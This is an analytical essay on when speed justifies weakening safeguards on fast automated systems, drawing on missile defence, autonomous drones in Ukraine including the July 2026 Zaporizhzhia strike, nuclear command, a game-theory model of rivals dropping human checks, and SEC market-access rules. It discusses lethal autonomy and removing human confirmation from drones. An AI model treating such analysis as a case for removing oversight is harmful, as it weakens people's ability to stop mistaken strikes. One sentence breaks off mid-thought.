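# Speed against safeguards: weakening checks on AI systems that must respond fast to adversaries

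## The conflict between speed and safeguards

Some automated systems have to act before an adversary's move takes effect. Weapons that shoot down missiles are the clearest example, but the same difficulty arises in nuclear warning, power grids and the defence of computer networks. To keep these systems from acting wrongly, the people who build and run them have somebody approve the shot, verify the order, or test the software before anyone relies on it. These checks take time. When time is short there is pressure to loosen them, and loosening them is right in some cases but not in others.

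A missile attack on a warship shows the problem on a small scale. On 30 January 2024, at about 11:30 at night, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. The destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, with no injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, reported that the missile came within about a mile of the ship, although the longer-range defences of US warships engage at 8 miles or more. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun under computer control, stopped it. Carl Schuster, a former Navy captain whom Lendon quotes, put the missile's speed at about 600 miles an hour, the gun's burst at two to three seconds, and the time left before impact at about four seconds.

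At that speed a missile covers 8 miles in 48 seconds and the last mile in six. In 48 seconds an officer could hear a report, look at a screen and give an order, though not comfortably. The gun itself needs two or three of the last six seconds, which leaves hardly any time to ask an officer for permission. Delay is also dangerous when the missile is shot down before it reaches the ship, because the wreckage keeps flying. Schuster said that large chunks can travel up to 500 metres, and that from about 200 metres they can go through the unarmoured parts of a ship. The missile comes some 270 metres closer each second, so five seconds spent asking permission would turn an intercept at one mile into one at less than 300 metres. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes these guns as made for automated responses faster than human reaction.

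### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any check that can stop or delay an action. The four kinds that matter here are human approval, authentication, testing before release, and limits on authority. They differ in how long they take and, more importantly, in when that time is needed.

Human approval means that a person reviews what the machine is about to do and decides whether to allow it. This takes as long as the person needs to understand the situation, plus any time spent on communication. It can be quick. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells an episode from the 1999 air war over Kosovo. The crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon with a camera in its nose toward a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered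 the weapon into an empty field. Nine seconds were enough, but the officer was already watching, had the controls in hand and had only one target to judge.

Authentication establishes that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. The standard example is the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter on nuclear and cyber command, describe such locks as separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, so the crew that has the weapon cannot fire it without the code. Entering the code is quick. The delay comes from reaching whoever holds it, and has no upper limit if an attack has cut the communication lines.

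Testing before release can take months or years, but it doesn't slow a weapon's response during an engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for evidence that a weapon works against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Troops go without the new weapon during testing, and such delays are a current complaint. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a Pentagon memo meant to reform the historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones. Testing may cause this delay more than once for weapons that keep learning after release. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, certification becomes less certain when such a system meets conditions that its testers never tried.

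Limits on authority confine a system to certain targets, a certain area or a certain length of time. They cause no delay as long as events stay inside the limits, but outside them the system has to stop or ask a human. Under a Department of Defense rule, for example, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. Waiting for that input brings back the delay of human approval.

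### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a system acts only after a person approves the action. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian program that picks out enemy equipment in drone and camera footage. Avengers can identify up to 12,000 items a week, but it does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets. That maximum rate is about one item every 50 seconds, day and night, which gives some idea of how much people have to approve when machines find the targets.

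With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx sometimes works this way. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a sailor normally controls the gun directly, but switches it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track and engage. This moves the sailor from in the loop to on the loop. Scharre (2018) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that fire under human supervision.

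When a system acts without a human in the loop, no person can intervene in time. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone carried a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna, and that Ukrainian air defence commanders inferred from what they found that it had guided itself. If the drone could not receive a signal, nobody could have called it off.

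These definitions depend heavily on the words "in time". Scharre observes that a supervisor needs time to notice that a machine is failing and to work out what to do, and the machine keeps acting meanwhile. A sailor who watches a Phalanx fire a three-second burst at the wrong object will probably not stop that burst, but can stop the next one. The sailor is therefore out of the loop for the single burst but on the loop for the engagement as a whole.

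Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, would drop the loop terms. He thinks they suggest continuous supervision of each shot, which even many ordinary weapons lack, and hide the judgement people exercise earlier, when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon. This is a fair point about responsibility, since somebody answers for every shot. But the loop terms are still useful for describing whether anyone can stop a particular mistake.

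### False alarms and missed attacks

The Gravely came within seconds of a missed attack, which is a real attack that gets no response in time. The opposite error is a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening. On 3 July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking aircraft and shot it down. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems and their operators, includes this case.

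How sure a defender should be before shooting depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the approaching object is an attack. Let F be the harm from shooting at something harmless, and M the harm from holding fire against a real attack. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from shooting and p × M from holding fire, so shooting is the better choice once p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the defender should shoot once p passes 10 percent, even when the object is probably harmless. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the defender should wait until p passes 90 percent.

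Time improves p because each additional radar sweep or answered radio call can move the estimate closer to zero or one. A faster trigger means deciding before that evidence arrives, when attackers and airliners still look much alike. Fewer responses come too late, but the same threshold produces more mistakes when there is less evidence. A defender who lowers the threshold to catch every attack will also shoot at more harmless objects. Better sensors can reduce both late responses and mistakes, while changing the trigger alone mostly trades one for the other.

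How good this exchange is depends on F and M, which vary enormously. A Phalanx that fires at nothing wastes ammunition, but a missile force that does so starts a nuclear war. This is why so many critics of forces kept ready to launch before an attack lands worry about false alarms, as Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* notes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right. Scharre relates that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Soviet side would have had only minutes to decide on a counterattack, and it is unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a genuine attack.

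### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave this conflict its best-known form in his work on nuclear command. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to work by accident or for someone without authority. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Narang (2020) describes it as a balance between positive control, which serves "always", and negative control, which serves "never".

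Both demands follow from the usual view of deterrence. An article in War on the Rocks explains that a threat to retaliate is thought credible only if retaliation is certain under all circumstances, but leaders also want to keep political control over the weapons. Feaver and Geers write that many measures for the "always" side pose risks for the "never" side, and vice versa. A coded lock keeps a rogue officer from firing, but it also stops a loyal one if the people with the code are dead. Pre-delegation, which is authority to act given in advance to a subordinate or a machine, removes that obstacle for both officers. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, which can make the other two harder to reconcile. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that the commands in charge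 of American nuclear weapons "have been asked to do the impossible."

The dilemma includes the two errors of the previous section, since a missed attack violates "always" and a launch on a false alarm violates "never", but it also covers other failures. "Never" rules out theft and mutiny, which may involve no alarm, and "always" fails if the launcher is broken.

The pattern applies to other systems too, though not completely. A ship's gun, for example, should always fire at a missile and never at an airliner. Feaver and Geers hold that the dilemma does not apply to cyber attacks as it does to nuclear ones, because the stakes are so much lower, and they think the case for taking the risks of pre-delegation is correspondingly weaker. But these systems can still fail in two ways, and many measures that make one failure less likely make the other more likely.

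### Three claims about speed

People who want to loosen a safeguard for the sake of speed may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse but need separate tests.

The simplest argument for weakening a check is that there is no time for it. Testing this means subtracting the time needed for detection, communication and the response itself from the time before the attack lands, then comparing the remainder, the decision window, with the time the check takes. On the Gravely, the last mile left a person three or four seconds, which is too short for a request to an officer. The Cipher Brief makes the same argument for Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones without a person approving each intercept. It says that in a mass attack, approving every intercept can lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire under rules set beforehand. But the result applies only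 to the check that was measured. Engineers can finish testing the software months before an attack, so a window of a few seconds is not a reason to test less. The window also leaves time for the gun to follow a rule that it may fire only at objects closing on the ship.

A different claim is that the check fits, but a rival who does without it gains an edge. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, made it in August 2016, in a remark that Scharre quotes. Other countries would build autonomous weapons with fewer constraints, Kendall said, and "we're going to have a fundamental disadvantage if we don't." A stopwatch cannot settle this. One has to find out whether the rival has really dropped the check, whether the time saved changes who wins, and what the rival pays in errors, since an army that shoots down its own aircraft faster has gained nothing. The complaint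 about slow approval of counter-drone weapons seems to me<br>

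## When a human check does not fit in the time available

A simple formula gives the decision window for a missile attack. Take a ship whose radar detects an incoming missile at a distance d. The crew wants to hit the missile no closer than r, because wreckage from a nearer hit could still reach the ship. At speed v the missile takes (d − r)/v seconds to get from d to r, and everything the defenders do has to fit into that time. Their interceptor, at speed u, needs r/u seconds to fly out to r. The system needs another s seconds to confirm that the radar echo is a real object, work out its path and ready a launcher. What is left is the window, W:

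W = (d − r)/v − r/u − s

If approval takes longer than W, the interceptor leaves too late to meet the missile at r.

Missiles that skim the sea make W small because the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. Radar waves bend a little around the Earth, and a common approximation for the greatest detection distance in kilometres is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, this distance is about 27.6 km, and a more powerful radar at the same height would not extend it.

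Suppose r is 5 km, u is 1 km per second and s is 6 seconds. These inputs do not describe any particular ship or missile. A missile at 0.3 km per second, slightly below the speed of sound, takes about 75 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km line. The interceptor's flight takes 5 of those seconds and processing takes 6, so about 64 seconds remain. A missile at 1 km per second covers the same distance in under 23 seconds, which leaves about 12 seconds after flight and processing.

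The second missile is a little over three times as fast, but it leaves less than a fifth of the window, because the 11 seconds for processing and the interceptor's flight stay the same. At about 2 km per second there would be no window. Raising the radar from 20 to 40 metres would add about 25 seconds against the slow missile but less than 8 against the fast one.

Twelve seconds can be enough for a person to judge a single target, as nine were for the weapons officer over Kosovo. If several missiles come over the horizon together, that person has to fit every approval into the same window. If each approval takes five seconds, one officer could approve 12 shots at the slow missiles but only two at the fast ones.

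Allowing time for a second shot shortens the window further. Suppose the crew needs two seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, and the second must hit the missile at 5 km. Against the fast missile, the first attempt would have to happen at 12 km. Putting 12 km into the formula as r gives a window of about minus two seconds, so even a ship with no human check would have to fire both interceptors at once. Against the slow missile, the crew could allow for a second shot and still have about 55 seconds for judgement.

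### Automatic modes in air defence

Navies and armies have faced this time constraint for decades. They usually handle it with an automatic mode that a person switches on and can stop, so the person decides before a missile arrives.

The Phalanx is the simplest example. In automatic mode it searches for objects closing on the ship, judges which of them are threats, and fires. It also tracks its own shells and corrects its aim. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to several kinds of missile. A crew member can order each launch, or the crew can set rules in advance about a target's speed, height and heading and let the system engage whatever meets them. Patriot, a land-based system, has a mode in which an operator orders each launch and another in which the computer launches at what it has classified as a threat unless the operator intervenes.

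The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive permits weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision for time-critical defence, especially of fixed installations and of platforms under saturation attack. A saturation attack uses more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one by one.

Switching to an automatic mode changes what happens when the officer runs out of time. With a human in the loop, an officer who is still undecided after 12 seconds has in effect held fire, so the likely error is a missed attack. With a human on the loop, the system shoots unless the officer vetoes it in that time, and the likely error becomes a shot at something harmless. Whether the change is wise therefore depends on which error is worse, as well as on the time available. It also depends on whether the officer can really use the veto, and the Patriot batteries that shot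 down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003 are a reason to doubt it.

A captain has much longer to decide whether to turn the mode on, and can spend an hour on it when entering dangerous waters. An hour is enough time to find out which airliners and friendly aircraft will pass and to keep the gun from firing in their direction. The captain can also decide when to switch the mode off.

### Windows in other fields

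People make the argument from speed for systems whose decision windows differ by several orders of magnitude. The missile rows in this table come from the worked example, and the other rows give rough magnitudes.

| Case | Time left for judgement | Can a person approve each act? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, missile at 0.3 km/s | About 64 seconds | Yes, unless many missiles arrive together |
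| Missile defence, missile at 1 km/s | About 12 seconds | Only one or two shots, by someone already watching |
| Nuclear launch on warning | Several minutes | Yes, though with little time to examine the warning |
| Grid protection against a short circuit | None; equipment must act in a fraction of a second | No |
| Cyber intrusion | From under a minute to many hours | Often, but not against the fastest intruders |

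There is time for a human decision on nuclear launch, though people often cite it as the supreme example of time pressure. A few minutes may be too short for a good decision, but that is a reason to find more time, not to remove the person. In contrast, nobody proposes human approval for the switches that disconnect a short-circuited power line, because a person could not react before the damage was done and an operator can usually reconnect a line that the equipment disconnected by mistake.

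### When the adversary cuts the link

An adversary can also prevent a human check, even when there is plenty of time, by cutting the connection between the person and the weapon. Many small attack drones in Ukraine send video to an operator, who steers them by radio. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the noise drowns out the operator's signal more easily as the drone gets closer. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when the drone descends. The operator is therefore most likely to lose control near the end of the flight, when aiming matters most.

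Both sides responded with drones that can finish an attack alone. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, which presents research by Ukraine's Molfar Intelligence Institute, describes a basic version in which the operator picks an object and software keeps the drone on course toward it, even if the object moves or the signal fails. Ukrainian units use this on the Hornet, an American-made drone that attacks Russian supply routes. According to an analyst quoted in The Counteroffensive's *How Ukraine is cutting off Russia’s land corridor to Crimea*, the Hornet recognises its designated target from about 300 to 400 metres away and guides itself from there. At an assumed speed of 100 km an hour, it covers that distance in 11 to 14 seconds, so the human decision is still recent when the drone hits.

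Russia's Lancet drone apparently has something similar. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a Lancet operator who can switch on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach. The report also shows how hard it is to judge autonomy from the outside. Ukrainian specialists studied footage of a Lancet strike in which software was supposed to have taken over, and concluded from the drone's movements that a person had probably steered it to the end.

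In all these cases a person has chosen the target. An operator can also give a drone only a route and a type of object to look for. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports an interview with Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who advises the government. He explained that an operator can give the drone a picture of a warehouse, send it in some direction and have it attack the first warehouse it finds. The Molfar researchers think that removing the confirmation step from a drone requires no new hardware or software.

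In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* held that drones generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By April 2026, CSIS judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them and carried computers powerful enough to recognise targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that Ukraine's AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents human control.

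Autonomy has advantages besides resistance to jamming. A drone that never transmits is hard to detect. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia's new AI-equipped Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing attack drones, may evade the usual detectors. The Molfar researchers point out that autonomy also lets an attacker hunt moving targets far behind the front without satellite links or chains of radio relays. It also helps protect drone operators, whom both armies target. The Cipher Brief mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week.

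These are real military advantages, but they would exist even without jamming. An army that gives them as its reason for weakening the human check is claiming an edge over its enemy, but it has not shown that the check is impossible.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. That night the regional administration reported two people dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, at one station, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026). The administration's account did not mention autonomy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

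The claim that the drone had acted on its own reached a wide audience on 24 August, when The New York Times published an investigation based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who had examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises their reconstruction, in which operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station. On the final stretch, it selected a target by itself, using software that had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. It then failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded nearby.

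There is good evidence that nobody was steering. Besides the missing antennas, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the investigation, mentions that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. According to UNIAN's *Плохой знак*, Beskrestnov had already announced on 1 July the discovery of a Molniya of this design, with only a camera and a computer on board. The day after the strike, he told NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that such drones also lack satellite navigation, so Ukrainian jammers have no effect on them.

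The evidence that the drone chose its own target is weaker. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna could be flying a preset route to a preset point. Only the software can show whether the drone chose its target. Ukrainian experts say that the drone's computer was unencrypted and contained terrain images and code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. The published accounts rely on these experts for what the code contained.

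The American chip company Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the newspaper's photographs was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. This identifies the hardware but not how the drone used it. The photographs were of two other drones, which had failed to explode. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

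There is therefore good evidence that no person could have called the drone off. Software probably picked the final target, but this has not been independently confirmed. According to Rzeczpospolita, CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. "First" may apply only to deaths, since the CSIS report had already stated in April that Russia kept using its autonomous drone despite civilian casualties.

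The people who sent the drone had time for a human check, because a petrol station does not move and they could choose the day and hour of the attack. An attacker who holds back because the link is down can usually try again later, whereas a ship that holds fire while an officer thinks may be hit. The harm from holding fire in the earlier calculation is therefore much smaller for the attacker, who should need much stronger evidence before striking without a check.

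The Molfar researchers argue that even an error rate of 25 percent would not matter to a side with enough cheap drones. This is true if each error only wastes a drone, but in a city an error can kill people nearby. An operator with a working video feed might have seen the building or the people in the way and turned the drone aside. It is unclear whether these operators would have done so, since they had chosen to aim at a petrol station in a city.

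### Where approval of each act is impossible

Requiring a person to approve each act is unsuitable when an attack or fault is already under way, a prepared person could not respond in time, and waiting means taking the damage. These conditions apply to the last-ditch defence of ships, defence against very fast or massed missiles, protective switches on power lines, and containment of the fastest network intrusions. They do not apply to an attack on a fixed target, even under heavy jamming, because a person can choose the target before the link fails, as happens with the Hornet.

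Whether operators have time to approve each interceptor drone's target depends on the size of the attack. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, described interceptors that home in by themselves after an operator picks out one incoming Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, and gives the order. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 50 metres a second and needs more than three minutes to cover 10 km, so an operator has time to approve a shot at one of them. When hundreds attack in one night, operators may not keep up, which is the argument for Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that doesn't need approval for each target. That is a reason to include a mode without individual approvals that people can switch on during a mass attack, but a poor reason to build an interceptor that never requires them.

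When there is no time to approve each shot, a person can still approve the mode, the area and the duration beforehand. A captain might allow automatic fire for two hours, and only at objects that fly below 100 metres and approach the ship at more than 250 metres a second. No airliner flies that fast so near the water. The computer can check these limits in a fraction of a second, so the checks use almost none of the time available to respond.

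Limits matter even more for a drone that cannot receive a signal. When it reaches them, it cannot get further input from an operator, as the American rule allows, and it can break off only if somebody programmed it to. NV gives the Molniya's range as 50 to 60 km. If it flies at about 100 km an hour, half an hour or more can pass between the last human decision and the explosion, compared with seconds for the Hornet. The approval may be out of date by then, because people can walk into the area in that time. Such an approval is easier to defend for a stretch of front that civilians have left than for a city street.

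In Zaporizhzhia, somebody apparently approved an area and a kind of target. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel containers as targets is likely a war crime. Whoever made that choice made it before the launch, with no incoming missile to limit their time.

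## How rivalry turns speed into a reason to remove checks

An army with plenty of time for a human check can still argue, as Frank Kendall did in 2016, that a rival without the check would be faster and would win. By 2026 this argument appeared in American targeting doctrine and in remarks by a British minister. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The side that decides faster tends to win.
2. Human approval limits how fast a side can decide.
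3. Rivals will stop requiring human approval.
4. Therefore we must be able to do without it too.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief about war at machine speed makes the case most fully. Military writers often divide a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The author argues that software can do the first two almost instantly, but a person doing the third is no faster than before. A rival that lets the machine take all four steps would be faster by orders of magnitude. The author concludes that keeping full human control against such an opponent guarantees defeat.

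The same piece sets limits that shorter versions of the argument leave out. It applies the argument to a narrow class of decisions, and more readily to repairing software on an isolated system than to choosing whom to kill, because a bad repair can be undone. The author also insists on evidence before release that a system deserves trust, from tests, trials and deliberate attempts to break it. Gathering this evidence "cannot be skipped because the adversary is moving fast," though the author concedes that most autonomous systems now entering service lack it.

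Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who promoted AI in the military, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Paul Scharre quoted the question in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025. Whether to copy such machines depends on how bad their decisions are, and a small model shows at what point copying them stops being worthwhile.

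### A model of the choice

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to keep or drop a human check. If only one side drops it, that side gains *a* and its rival loses *a*. Any side that drops the check also takes on an expected harm *c*, the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, so the gains cancel and each side ends with −*c*. The table shows the result for one side.

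| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps it | 0 | −a |
| This side drops it | a − c | −c |

Dropping the check is better when a is greater than c, whatever the rival does. If the rival keeps the check, the condition for dropping it is a − c > 0, and if the rival drops it, the condition is −c > −a, which is equivalent.

If a = 3 and c = 1, dropping the check raises a side's payoff from 0 to 2 when its rival keeps the check, and from −3 to −1 when its rival drops it. Each side therefore gains 2 by dropping the check, whatever the other does. But if both drop it, each gets −1, whereas each would get 0 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

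If c rises to 4, a side that drops the check alone ends at −1 instead of 0. If its rival has already dropped the check, it ends at −4 by doing the same and −3 by keeping the check. Keeping the check is now better in both cases. One answer to Work's question is therefore that, if the machines' decisions are bad enough, a side is better off keeping the check even when its competitor drops it.

In this simple version, the third premise makes no difference. A side gains by dropping the check when a is greater than c and loses when c is greater than a, whether or not its rival keeps the check. Officials who cite ruthless adversaries as their reason for dropping it must have a slightly different situation in mind, one where falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps.

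Suppose that a side gains 1 by getting ahead, loses 4 by falling behind, and loses 2 through accidents if it drops the check. If its rival keeps the check, a side does better to keep its own, because dropping it yields 1 − 2 = −1 and keeping it yields 0. If the rival has dropped the check, the side does better to drop its own too, because that yields −2 instead of −4. Both sides can therefore keep the check indefinitely if each is confident that the other will, but either will drop it if it wrongly believes the other already has. This fits the many officers who would rather keep control but do not want to be the last to give it up. Reliable information about the rival is therefore very valuable, but it is hard to get if removing a drone's confirmation step takes only a software change.

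The model is also limited because c includes only the harm that the side dropping the check cares about. A commander may give little weight to civilians in an enemy city. Some accidents also hurt the rival, for instance by starting a war that neither side wanted. Suppose again that a = 3 and c = 1, but that each side, by dropping its check, also inflicts accident harm of 5 on the other. A side still does better by 2 if it drops its own check, because keeping it would not prevent the harm its rival inflicts. Yet when both sides make this sensible choice, each now ends at −6.

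Nobody has measured a or c for these weapons, so the numbers are only illustrative. An advocate of dropping the check has to establish that the military gain is large and outweighs the harm from accidents.

### Does the faster side win?

When a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, seconds decide the outcome. There is some evidence that speed matters in air combat too. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* mentions simulated dogfights between AI agents and experienced pilots, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Scharre, the agents could perform manoeuvres that a human pilot's body could not withstand. But that advantage comes partly from having no body in the cockpit, and the fights were simulated.

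The evidence is much thinner for whole campaigns. Scharre thinks that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a technology mattered more than having it first or having the best version. Armies seldom know what works until they fight. In Ukraine both sides fly huge numbers of drones, yet the front lines have stayed fairly static. Scharre attributes this partly to the drones, which let defenders see an assault gathering and prepare for it. Faster sensing and striking have made attacking harder there and have not produced quick victories.

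Drones that choose their own targets are harder to jam, but this is not evidence for the first premise, because a drone that took two minutes to choose a target would have the same advantage.

The Cipher Brief piece supports its claim about speed mainly with figures from cyber security, where attackers have been exploiting newly disclosed software flaws sooner and sooner. These figures measure how fast attackers act, but do not compare results for defenders with and without human review. The piece offers no comparable measurements for physical combat. The value of a is therefore clearly large in the last-ditch defence of ships and bases, but unproven in most other fighting.

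### How much time approval takes

Removing human approval saves only the time that approval takes, which may be a small part of the total response time. Suppose an artillery unit needs five minutes to find a target, one minute to approve the strike, and four minutes to aim and fire. Removing approval would cut the total from ten minutes to nine. A commander who wants to strike faster would do better to look for savings in the other nine minutes first.

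If software then cuts the search from five minutes to five seconds, the total falls to 305 seconds and approval makes up about a fifth of it. In a computer network, software might find and close a hole in two seconds. A minute of human approval would then make up 97 percent of the total, and removing it would make the response 31 times as fast. So the second premise becomes stronger as engineers automate the other steps. Scharre draws the same contrast between physical war, where logistics set the pace, and cyber operations, which already move at machine speed.

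### Will rivals drop the check?

Russia's V2U and its new Molniyas are evidence that at least one army has sent out drones no person could call back, but they do not show that Russia has taken people out of targeting in general. Officials often state the third premise more broadly than the evidence allows. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," without naming a competitor or a system. Planners in Moscow or Beijing could make the same claim about the United States, whose doctrine now allows for completely autonomous systems in the future. When one side takes precautions because its rival might drop the check, the rival has a reason to do the same.

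Commanders also have their own reasons to keep control. They answer for what a weapon hits, and a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill their own troops. Scharre told Rodriguez that American officers strongly believe humans should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. He attributed this belief to the scepticism of anyone who has seen AI get things wrong. According to Semafor, a senior US special operations officer likewise wanted troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it. In the model's terms, these officers believe that c is high.

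Scharre nevertheless expects competition to wear this preference down. He describes today's automatic missile defence as a small area of machine control that could spread along an entire front. Thousands of drones on both sides would then fight each other while people could only adjust their general instructions, like a coach on the sidelines. He expects this to take several decades. The strike in Zaporizhzhia, less than a year after he spoke, involved a handful of drones finding their own targets, far short of the networked swarms he has in mind. He also thinks the outcome is not fixed, because armies can choose how they use the technology.

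Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" for the rivalry between the United States and China because AI accounted for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. He sees a competition over which organisation can adopt the technology well. Spending has grown since. According to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, the American budget for 2027 sets aside $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, or 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion that President Trump requested for defence that year. This figure is not directly comparable with Scharre's because it includes ordinary drones with human pilots.

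The pressure is also unequal. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued that a country is most likely to accept risky automation when it fears losing its secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after being attacked. Such a country could lose everything by falling behind, so it might drop a check even at a high c. They also thought that cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting AI for nuclear operations. But they warned that if automation gives one side a large advantage in conventional forces, the weaker side may rely more on its nuclear weapons. The winner of a race in conventional speed could therefore face a more dangerous opponent, a risk that the model's a leaves out.

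### How a regulator kept checks in the stock market

Scharre compares the military competition with high-frequency trading, in which programs compete to react to prices first. American stock markets had a similar problem, and a regulator dealt with part of it.

Only an exchange's members can send orders to it directly. Before 2010, some member brokers let trading firms use their access to send orders that skipped the broker's checks. The checks took a tiny fraction of a second, but high-frequency traders cared about delays that small. A broker who insisted on checks risked losing these customers to one who did not. In the model's terms, a was the extra business and c was the broker's expected loss from a customer's runaway program. An error could also disturb prices for everyone else, but the broker had little reason to take that harm into account.

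In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires all brokers with access to an exchange to run automatic checks on each order before it reaches the market. The checks must stop orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes, for example because the price is far out of line or the same order has just been sent. The broker must control these checks and cannot rely on the trading firm to run them.

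The rule imposed the same kind of delay on all competitors at once, so a broker no longer fell behind competitors by checking orders. The SEC could also punish a broker who cheated, which made dropping the check less attractive. With a = 3 and c = 1, an expected penalty of 3 lowers the payoff for dropping the check alone from 2 to −1. The rule required a check that a machine could finish in time, because requiring a person to approve each order would have ended high-frequency trading.

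The rule did not prevent every accident. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's checks did not meet the rule's requirements and fined the firm $12 million. Still, the SEC had the authority to investigate the failure and punish the firm.

Armies have no equivalent of the SEC-supervised brokers that traders must go through to buy shares on an American exchange. A drone can reach its target without passing through anything a regulator controls. Governments would have to agree on common limits and find ways to verify them, as they are trying to do in international negotiations on autonomous weapons.

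### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose last confirmed reissue was in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association has criticised the directive for never clarifying what levels are appropriate. The phrase does not rule out a judgement that a commander makes about an area and a period of time, before the weapon finds any target.

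The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A weapon that pursues only the particular targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Selecting a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, counts as selecting particular targets, but selecting a general type, such as a model of tank, does not. Under the American definition, a drone sent to attack the first warehouse it finds would be autonomous, while the Hornet, which homes in on an object its operator picked, would be semi-autonomous.

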